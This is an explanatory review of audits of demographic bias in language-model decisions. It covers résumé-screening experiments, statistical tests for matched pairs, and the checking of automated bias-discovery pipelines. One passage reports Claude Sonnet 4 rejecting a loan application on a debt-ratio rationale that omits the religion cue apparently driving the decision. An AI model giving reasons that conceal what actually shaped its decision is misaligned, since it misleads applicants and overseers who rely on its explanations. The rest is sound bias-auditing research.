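# Gender, race and religion biases in language-model decisions: what manual audits found and how automated bias discovery is checked against them

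## How matched applications reveal bias

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests. Employers can use one to sort job applications, and lenders, universities and hospitals could use one for similar work. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether such models decide differently about people who differ only in apparent gender, race or religion. Most of these tests are manual audits, in which people choose in advance which attributes to test and how. A newer approach is the discovery pipeline, an automated system that proposes attributes that might sway a model and then tests each one. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline, and part of their evidence that it works is that it rediscovered what manual audits had found. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the audits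 are.

Most of the audits borrow their method, the correspondence experiment, from studies of human employers. The researcher submits applications that are identical except for one detail that indicates the applicant's group, and compares the decisions. This detail, called the cue, can be a name, a pronoun, a college, a dialect or an explicit statement of the group. Two versions of an application that differ only in the cue form a matched pair. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, in percentage points.

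### Experiments on employers

In 1967 the British research agency Political and Economic Planning sent matched actors of different ethnic backgrounds to look for jobs and housing. The British Academy's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market* calls this a world first that paved the way for the Race Relations Act of 1968. But nobody could show that two actors had behaved alike in front of an employer, and one who expected discrimination might unintentionally act in ways that confirmed the expectation. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace this objection to the sociologist Robin Ward in 1969.

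In the same year, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with letters. According to Riach and Rich's encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke matched applicants called John or Mary Robinson against applicants with Indian names, such as Santokh Singh, and against immigrants from the West Indies. The Robinsons were twice as likely as the Indian applicants to get an interview. The test found no significant discrimination against the West Indian applicants. Letters let the researchers control every word, but an employer who received two identical letters would have detected the test, so they wrote different letters with equivalent qualifications and alternated which letter each group used. Riach and Rich also ask researchers to publish four counts for every set of pairs: both invited, both rejected, only the first invited, and only the second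 invited.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known American experiment. The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, usually four to an advertisement, and assigned the names at random. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 points, or about 50% more callbacks for the White-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience did. At 88% of the advertisements the two groups fared equally, nearly always because nobody got a call. Employers favoured the White-sounding names at 8.4% of all advertisements and the African-American-sounding names at 3.5%, and the gap in callbacks comes entirely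 from that difference.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they measured callbacks rather than hiring, and some employers may not have noticed the names. A more serious objection is that a distinctively Black name may also suggest a poorer family, so employers may have been reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relation. Consistent with this, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) compared first names within each combination of race and sex and did not detect any effect of the particular name.

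In a far larger experiment, they sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest US companies. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. White-named applicants were therefore 9% more likely to be contacted, compared with 50% in the Boston and Chicago study. The gaps in percentage points are closer, and the proportional gap is smaller here largely because these employers contacted far more applicants overall.

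Papers on language models quote two figures for this study. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjustment for employer and occupation. The study's published article gives 2.1 points in its abstract and main regression, and this is the better baseline. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and wrote that it exceeds the human gap, but it matches the human gap when the baseline is 2.1.

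Kline and colleagues found an average gender gap of almost exactly zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points. In an audit of language models, one model is more like one firm than like a labour market, so averaging over several models can hide gaps that cancel out. Averaging over many kinds of job can do the same.

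### When the decision-maker is a model

Comparing how often a screening system passes each group cannot establish bias. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires roughly this comparison, dividing the selection rate for each race and gender category by that of the most-selected category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with such ratios. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, but even exact ones could not have shown whether the model treated the groups differently or the applicants themselves differed. So the researchers made eight versions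 of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and compared the scores across versions.

Models suit this design better than employers do. If each request starts afresh, the two versions can be identical except for the cue, with no risk of exposing the test. Models also take less effort to test. Kline and colleagues took 13 months to collect about 42,000 pairs of applications, whereas Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to each of 14 models.

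A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request differently the next time. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which governs this randomness, to zero so that each decision would be repeatable. With the randomness left on, some matched applications get different decisions by chance alone, so auditors need to know the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when an identical request is repeated.

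A model can also write out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers can check this text for the cue, but the cue may be missing even when it changed the outcome. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, assessed two loan applications that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other, which had the same ratio, on the ground that creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions but rarely appears as a reason.

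Matched applications can reveal bias only if the reader infers the intended race or gender from the cue, so researchers need to check this for models as well as people. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked members of the public in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many did not recognise as African-American. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models themselves for the race and gender of the synthetic applicants, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched what was intended. Finding no effect from names still doesn't rule out bias, because a language model may respond to other details. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

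### Shifts, unfairness and stereotypes

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute. Whether the shift is unfair depends on the task. A preference for Spanish speakers makes sense at a help desk with Spanish-speaking callers but is hard to defend for a job that needs no second language. By this definition, a model that favours women by 3 points is as biased as one that favours men by 3 points.

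Whether a measured bias amounts to illegal discrimination is a separate question. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race has nominally broken that law, though they think it unclear whether the statistics from a matched-application experiment could win a case alone. An audit of a model is further removed from a violation, because the model's answers affect no real applicant until an employer acts on them. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes widely used screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

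Decisions about people also differ from stereotypes in text. A model that continues a story about a nurse with "she" and one about an engineer with "he" has reproduced a stereotype, but nobody has gained or lost an interview. A model that stereotypes in text may not make biased decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues took the demographic categories from SALT, a benchmark whose creators had reported biases in debates and career advice, and used them in a decision task. They found no significant shift in the model they tested, Gemma-2-9B-it. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model and one task, but it is enough reason not to count a stereotype in text as a finding about decisions.

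### Counting the pairs that split

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 matched pairs of job applications, in which one version suggests group A and the other group B, and gets these results:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 600 | 40 |
| **A rejected** | 15 | 345 |

The model accepts 640 of the A versions (64.0%) and 615 of the B versions (61.5%), a gap of 2.5 percentage points in favour of A. In 945 pairs, the cue made no difference to the decision. The other 55 are discordant pairs, in which the two versions received different decisions, and only these pairs determine the direction of the gap.

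McNemar's test uses only these. If the cue had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss, and 55 of them should divide roughly evenly. With *b* pairs favouring A and *c* favouring B, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

The continuity correction subtracts 1 because counts are whole numbers, while the reference distribution, chi-squared with one degree of freedom, is continuous. For 40 against 15, the result is (25 − 1)² / 55 = 10.5, and *p* is about 0.001. If the cue had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

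A gap of the same size can be statistically insignificant. If the pairs had split 140 to 115, the gap would still be 2.5 points, but the statistic would be only 2.3 and *p* about 0.13. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs from each job posting, so they repeated their analysis with the posting as the unit.

If the researcher had planned only this comparison, *p* = 0.001 would easily pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But suppose the same data came from a search over 100 attributes. At a threshold of 0.05, that search would produce about five false alarms even if no attribute had any effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. Since 0.001 is above this new threshold, the result no longer counts as a finding, even though the model's behaviour is the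 same.

The result narrowly misses the threshold. If one pair had gone the other way, making the split 41 to 14, *p* would have been just under 0.0005 and the search would have reported a bias. Manual audits face a milder version of this problem. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial gaps, which lowered their corrected threshold to 0.0036, and two results that passed at 0.05 were no longer significant.

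A discovery pipeline's results are hard to interpret, both when it reports a bias and when it doesn't. When Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline reported that the model QwQ-32B favours job applicants who speak Spanish, no earlier audit existed to compare it with. The model may really have that bias, or the automatic rewriting of the résumés may have changed something besides the language. If an attribute is missing from the output, it may have no effect on the model's decisions, the pipeline may never have proposed it, or the effect may have fallen just short of the corrected threshold. Builders therefore need to test the pipeline on cases where they already know the answer. They can plant a bias by instructing a model to favour one group, then check whether the pipeline detects it. They can also use a reference finding, which is an earlier audit result that the pipeline should reproduce. A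 reference finding is less certain than a planted bias, because builders have to trust the audit and trust that its result still holds for the model and task they are testing.

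## Résumé screening experiments that change only the name

A model can screen job applications by giving each résumé a score, or a yes or no, one at a time. This task is the closest to the experiments on employers, so it is a natural first place to look for findings to check an automated pipeline against. The audits find fairly consistently that models released since 2024 favour women. Their findings on race differ, and their findings on GPT-3.5, which most of them tested, contradict one another.

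### An early null result

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, adapted the Boston and Chicago experiment for GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. They used 334 résumés and 24 job categories, according to NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*. Names indicated race and gender, and added wording indicated pregnancy, political affiliation or a career break for parenthood. The models had to match résumés to job categories and summarise them for an employer. Race and gender made no detectable difference, but pregnancy and political affiliation did.

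A name and a mention of pregnancy are hardly comparable cues, because every résumé has a name, while a line about a pregnancy is unusual and gives the model something extra to react to. So this result may not mean that developers had taught the models to ignore names and had forgotten about pregnancy.

Gao and colleagues discount the null result on the ground that the scraped résumés differed in education, experience and skills, which would make the effect of race hard to isolate. This objection seems mistaken, since Veldanda and colleagues inserted the attributes into the résumés themselves and could compare versions of the same one. The size of the sample is a bigger problem. A design's minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap it would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For matched pairs and a significance threshold of 0.05, it is roughly

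2.8 × √(*d* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the share of them that are discordant. When Gao and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of pairs were discordant. At that rate, 334 pairs would reliably reveal only gaps of about 3.7 points or more, while the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used would reveal a gap of 0.4 points. Running the same résumés against several job categories helps somewhat, but Veldanda and colleagues could still have missed a gap of 2 points.

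### Three audits that found higher scores for women

Gaebler and colleagues made their eight versions of each teaching application by changing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Mistral models and four versions of Claude. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's interview answers, wrote a summary, and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. On average, the models scored women moderately higher than men. They also generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants, though these differences varied more and were smaller in the Mistral models.

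The school district is unusually diverse, and its name might lead a model to favour applicants who resemble the pupils. Gaebler and colleagues therefore replaced the name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, but GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority applicants. It also did so when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

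Names can also suggest class and nationality, so in *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed them from 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction. They made three versions of each résumé: one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female", and one with no gender line. The experiment therefore tests the effect of stating gender explicitly. They had ten models score each version from 0 to 10, then ranked the three versions of each résumé by score.

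All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average. The difference was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of them, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It tended to be largest in healthcare, where most workers are women. Wang and colleagues also cut the résumés to roughly 10, 40 and 60% of their content to test whether the models were using gender to guess at missing qualifications. For eight models the gap didn't depend on length, so such guessing probably doesn't explain it.

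It is hard to know what these rankings would mean for an applicant, because a lead of half a point and a lead of three points produce the same ranks. When Wang and colleagues compared the scores themselves, no model had a significant gap, although they used a strict significance threshold of 0.0005 to allow for 100 tests.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test, in which GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each applicant's experience, education, skills and name rather than using matched pairs, so the groups were alike on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and white women 0.22 points higher, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower.

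Those are tiny differences on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cutoff. An employer that hired everyone who scored at least 80 would hire about 35% of the applicants. Compared with white men with similar résumés, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points above white women. An audit that pooled men and women would have missed most of these differences, because Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points below white applicants. The pattern held for jobs with many and with few female workers. It also held when the researchers added a full job description, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

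The 2024 preprint covers only GPT-3.5. For the version published in 2025, the researchers added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Llama 3. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they report that these models also favour women and disadvantage Black men.

### Fourteen models under one design

Gao and colleagues instead ran one experiment on many models to see whether the direction of bias had changed over time. They used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, choosing firms to match those in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For each advertisement, they invented four matched pairs of applicants, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. They gave the model the advertisement's firm, job title, location and date, but no description of the work, and asked it to answer in one word whether to invite the applicant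 to a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, which produced its 2.12-point gap in favour of White names. The model accepted 91% of all applicants, so the gap looks larger in rejections. It rejected about 10% of the Black-named applicants and 8% of the White-named ones.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names at the 0.05 threshold, though the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were not significant after Bonferroni correction. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points, with 2,183 discordant pairs favouring the Black name and 1,460 favouring the White name.

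For gender, the researchers compared 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in 1,750 pairs and women in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women at the 0.05 threshold, though Gemma-4-31B's gap of 0.18 points was not significant after correction. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. An asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after correction. The acceptance rates come from the race comparison.

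| Model | Release | Accepted | Race: favours | Gender: favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | White, 2.12* | men, 1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | Black, 0.35 | women, 5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | Black, 0.61* | women, 1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | Black, 3.01* | women, 0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | Black, 0.16 | women, 0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | Black, 0.37 | women, 0.03 |
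| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | Black, 0.16 | women, 0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | Black, 1.04* | women, 2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | Black, 0.70* | women, 0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | Black, 0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | Black, 1.04* | women, 0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | Black, 0.14 | men, 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | Black, 0.67* | women, 0.18 |
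| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | Black, 1.60* | women, 0.67* |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025. They also report that GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, accepted 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although the prompt and the advertisements were the same. They do not explain the difference, and nothing in the design accounts for it, so the model's null result on race deserves little weight.

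### Does the direction depend on the model's generation?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has reversed across model generations. In their account, the oldest model reproduced the preferences of human employers, its successors favoured minority names, and the newest are approaching neutrality.

The first step of this account rests on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It is the only model in the panel from 2023, and it also accepted far more applicants than most of the others. Names could matter differently when a model rejects only the worst 9% of applicants than when it accepts only the best 25%.

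The evidence for a move towards neutrality is even weaker. It comes from three OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.4-mini, which is neutral. Across the whole panel, the average gap in favour of Black names was 1.0 points for models from 2024, 0.5 for 2025 and 0.9 for 2026. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap.

Gao and colleagues also observe that models which favour White names tend to favour men, and they suggest that a single mechanism shifts both preferences. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps in the table is about 0.3. It is roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the later models provide no evidence of a shared mechanism.

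The most serious difficulty is that other researchers' tests of GPT-3.5 found bias in different directions. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had the model score résumés and, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, found that it favoured male and White names. This result agrees with that of Gao and colleagues, but the results of the other four audits do not.

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | What the model did | Gender | Race |
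|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | matched résumés to job categories | no effect found | no effect found |
| Gaebler and colleagues | scored teaching applications, 1–5 | favoured women | favoured minority applicants |
| Wang and colleagues | scored résumés, 0–10 | favoured women | not tested |
| An and colleagues | scored résumés, 0–100 | favoured women | scored Black men lowest and Black women highest |
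| Armstrong and colleagues | scored résumés | favoured men | favoured White names |
| Gao and colleagues | answered yes or no | favoured men | favoured White names |

Some of the disagreement may arise because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues used the November 2023 version, while Gao and colleagues give a release date of May 2023 and no version number. But version differences can't be the whole explanation, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening audits of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none.

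Other older models besides GPT-3.5 also favoured women. Six of the eight models that Gaebler and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, and women scored higher across the eight models. If gender bias reversed between 2023 and 2024, it did so only under some audit designs. The finding that GPT-3.5 favours White men is therefore a safe reference for a pipeline only if the pipeline uses much the same prompt, applicants and scale as the audit that found it.

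The evidence about newer models is more consistent for gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 of the *JobFair* résumés in the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Five recent models rated them from 1 to 10, and the versions with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, which is good evidence that the name caused it. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference.

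Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job advertisements and found that most steered equally qualified women towards lower-paid work. This need not conflict with findings that models give women higher scores, because a model could score women higher for any particular job and still steer them towards lower-paid ones. A pipeline that measured only overall acceptance would miss this pattern.

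*Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit, compared named résumés with a nameless copy and found that the direction of a name's effect can change from one résumé to the next. One version of DeepSeek raised its rating only for female names. Only one model, a version of ChatGPT, raised its rating for Black names alone, and it did so on an underqualified résumé. A version of Claude rated Black, Hispanic and White names all higher than no name on two well-qualified résumés, and a version of Gemini rated all three lower on an underqualified one. The models may have been reacting partly to the presence of a name, an effect that comparing two named versions of a résumé would remove.

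The newer results on race appear to conflict. An and colleagues report that 2024 models disadvantage Black men, while Gao and colleagues find that models from that year favour Black names or show no gap. Both could be right, because Gao and colleagues pooled men and women when comparing races, and a preference for Black women could outweigh or cancel a penalty for Black men. Their gender comparison used all four combinations of race and gender, so they have the data to check this, but they report only the pooled gaps.

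### Whether post-training overcorrects

When a model favours women or Black applicants, the opposite of what human employers have so often done, the usual explanation is that its developers overcorrected. On this view, the model picks up preferences for men and White people from the text it is first trained to predict. Developers then train it not to discriminate during post-training, the stage that shapes how it answers and behaves.

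Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the preference for women and credit the idea to Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had suggested something similar in *Hire Me or Not?* after finding that GPT-4o-mini favoured women in questions about occupations. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of post-training, because models from different years or companies also differ in their training text, size and many other ways.

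If the idea is right, a base model, which has had only the initial training, should favour men and White applicants, and post-training should reverse that preference. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different developer and all released in 2025 or later.

Their main experiment differs from the audits above in that the model chose between two applicants. Bone and colleagues wrote ten such choices for each of 76 occupations. They then made eight versions of one applicant in each choice, using names to indicate race and gender and a graduation date to indicate age. Each model judged every version 20 times, half of them with the applicants in reverse order. The researchers also controlled for how well each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. Pooling the ten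 models gives these average gaps, in percentage points:

| | Base models favour | Shift with post-training | Post-trained models favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | white applicants, 0.3 | 1.5 towards Black applicants | Black applicants, 1.2 |
| Gender | women, 2.0 | 1.1 towards women | women, 3.1 |
| Age | younger applicants, 2.1 | 3.6 towards younger applicants | younger applicants, 5.7 |

The gender result fits poorly with the overcorrection hypothesis, because these base models already favoured women and post-training had no preference for men to correct. Post-training added about a third of the final gap, and much of that came from one model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without that model, the average shift falls to 0.5 points, which is still statistically significant. The preference for women shrank in three of the ten models.

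Two models produce nearly all of the average shift from slightly favouring white applicants to favouring Black ones, so the race result is weaker evidence of overcorrection than it first appears. Google's Gemma 3 went from favouring white applicants by 7.1 points to 0.2, and IBM's Granite 4 went from favouring white applicants by 6.5 points to favouring Black applicants by 1.0. Without these two models, the average shift is close to zero and no longer significant. Even in these two, post-training mostly removed a large gap, with little or no overshoot. Moonlight, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looks more like an overcorrected model, because it had no racial gap before post-training and favoured Black applicants by about 5 points afterwards.

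The base models' racial gaps may also be an unreliable baseline. Whether an applicant's skills matched the job had almost no effect on the base version of Granite 4's choices and little effect on the base version of Gemma 3's. After post-training, it had a strong effect on both. A base model is built to continue text and may not be screening applicants in any useful sense, so its racial gap could reflect a tendency to pick certain names more than an assessment of the applicants.

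Eight of the ten models moved against older applicants. If post-training generally pushed models to compensate groups that employers disadvantage, we would expect the opposite. Developers may have concentrated on race and gender and neglected age, but that is a narrower claim than the original hypothesis.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so Bone and colleagues could follow one model through the stages of post-training. The base model favoured Black applicants by 2.0 points. That preference vanished in the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and did not return. The preference for women stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 points throughout. A later stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, barely changed either gap. This is evidence against Hoffstedde and colleagues' version of the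 hypothesis, in which training on human feedback causes these preferences, though only for one model.

Bone and colleagues found qualitatively similar results when they repeated the experiment with a single applicant rated from 1 to 10, so the results probably don't depend on making the model choose between two people. A more important limitation is that all ten models are recent, and their base versions may have been trained on a good deal of text written by earlier, post-trained chatbots. A preference that began in one generation's post-training could therefore reach the next through its initial training.

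The comparison therefore gives little support to overcorrection as a general explanation of recent models' behavior, and it doesn't show what changed after GPT-3.5. Testing that would require base and post-trained versions of models from 2023. Both versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are publicly available, so researchers could test them with Gao and colleagues' prompt.

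## Written decision scenarios and word-association tests

Résumé audits cover only hiring, and comparable files for loans, housing or organ transplants are hard to get, so some researchers write short cases and ask a model to decide them. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues did this for 70 kinds of decision in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) and found that Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people. In 2024, another group had models assign pairs of people to jobs and activities, and found that the assignments mostly followed familiar stereotypes against the same groups. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but the studies' disagreement still matters to anyone choosing a reference finding.

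### Seventy cases about one person

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to test uses of language models that nobody had tried yet. They asked a language model to list decisions that people might hand over to one, and then to write a short case for each. Each case had blanks for the person's age, race and gender, and ended with a question that the person would want answered "yes".

In one case, the model must decide whether a patient with severe kidney disease should get priority for a transplant when kidneys are scarce. The patient has a closely matched donor, has quit smoking and has attended every counselling session, but is slightly overweight. GenderBench's *DiscriminationTamkin*, which documents a later gender-bias test built on the same material, uses this case as its example.

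The researchers filled the blanks either with an explicit age, race and gender, as in "a 20-year-old white female", or with an age and a name that suggests the person's race and gender. The explicit method used nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which gives 135 versions of each case, or 9,450 across the 70 cases.

A language model also filled in the details of each case, because pronouns and other wording have to agree with them. GenderBench reports that this step introduced noise, and its test leaves out some of the items. If the rewriting changed anything besides the cue, two versions of a case are no longer a matched pair.

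### From a probability to a score

Most of the résumé audits counted acceptances or averaged ratings. Tamkin and colleagues used something finer. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for each word that could come next, so they took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then converted the probability of "yes", *p*, into log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

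The log-odds are zero when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below. They change when *p* falls from 95% to 90%, even though the model would normally answer "yes" in both cases. Reading probabilities directly also removes nearly all the random variation between runs. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), an audit of yes-or-no decisions in English and Dutch, checked this on 200 cases and found that the probability of "yes" had a standard deviation of less than 0.000004.

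Some cases are much easier to approve than others, so a simple average would mix differences between people with differences between cases. Tamkin and colleagues separated them with a mixed-effects regression, which has roughly this form:

log-odds of "yes" = usual level for the case + effects of age, gender and race + remainder.

The regression estimates an average effect for each attribute and lets that effect vary from case to case. A group's discrimination score is the difference in log-odds between its members and a 60-year-old white man, who is always the baseline. A positive score means that the model favours the group.

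The percentage-point gap that a score represents depends on the starting probability. A score of 0.5 for a group adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the baseline man has a 50% chance of "yes", his odds are 1 to 1 and a group member's are 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62% and a gap of 12 points. If he starts at 90%, his odds are 9 to 1 and the group member's are 14.8 to 1, which is a probability of 93.7% and a gap of less than 4 points. Comparing a discrimination score with the gaps from résumé audits therefore requires knowing how often the model outputs "yes".

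### What Claude 2 favoured, and what instructions changed

Claude 2 was more likely to say yes to women and non-binary people than to men, and to people of every other racial group tested than to white people. It was less likely to say yes to people over 60 than to younger people. The racial and gender effects were larger when the case stated the attributes than when a name suggested them. Claude 2 may have reacted less to names, or it may have inferred race and gender from them with less certainty, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

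Tamkin and colleagues then added sentences to the request that said discrimination was illegal, told the model to ignore demographic details, stressed the importance of not discriminating, or asked the model to reason about avoiding bias before it answered. The first two worked especially well. Together they brought the scores close to zero and left the decisions otherwise much like the original ones. However, these cases were short and tidy, and later auditors found that similar instructions failed when the prompts contained realistic details about a job.

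### The same cases on GPT-4

In December 2023, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, ran the 70 cases on OpenAI's GPT-4. They counted "yes" answers instead of computing log-odds:

| Person in the case | "Yes" with attributes stated | "Yes" with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| Men | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Black people | 90.8% | 88.5% |
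| White people | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| People in their 20s | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| People aged 100 or more | 88.4% | 86.3% |

All three of GPT-4's differences are in the same direction as Claude 2's when the attributes are stated. The gender and race differences reverse when names are used instead, but they are under half a point. Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 treated the groups almost alike.

The evidence that GPT-4 was less biased than Claude 2 is weaker than it looks. A model that answers yes nine times out of ten probably favours yes by a wide margin in most of these cases, so its probability of yes can shift without changing the answer, and a count of answers misses such shifts. If the 70 cases are treated as one, the 1.6-point gap in favour of Black people corresponds to about 0.18 in log-odds. A proper comparison would need each model's probability of yes in each case.

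Other single-person tests also found a bias in favour of women. *Discrimination by LLMs* reports that GPT-3.5 favoured women in Dutch cases that stated the person's gender, and that younger people did better than 65-year-olds. Gao and colleagues asked later models for one-word decisions on job applicants, and most of the models favoured women. These tests used different cases from Tamkin and colleagues' test, so they support the direction of its finding but can't confirm the size.

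### An association test for models

Bai and colleagues reran the 70 cases because they suspected that such tests were too obvious. Psychologists have long known that people who express egalitarian views may still respond faster when a test pairs a disadvantaged group with something negative. The Implicit Association Test compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, "Black" shares a key with "unpleasant" and when it shares one with "pleasant". Researchers still dispute what the test reveals about a person and how well it predicts behaviour.

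A model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so Bai and colleagues used a written task. The model receives a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as Julia and Ben, and must write one label after each word. Half the words might concern home and family and the other half careers. The score is the share of family words labelled Julia plus the share of career words labelled Ben, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

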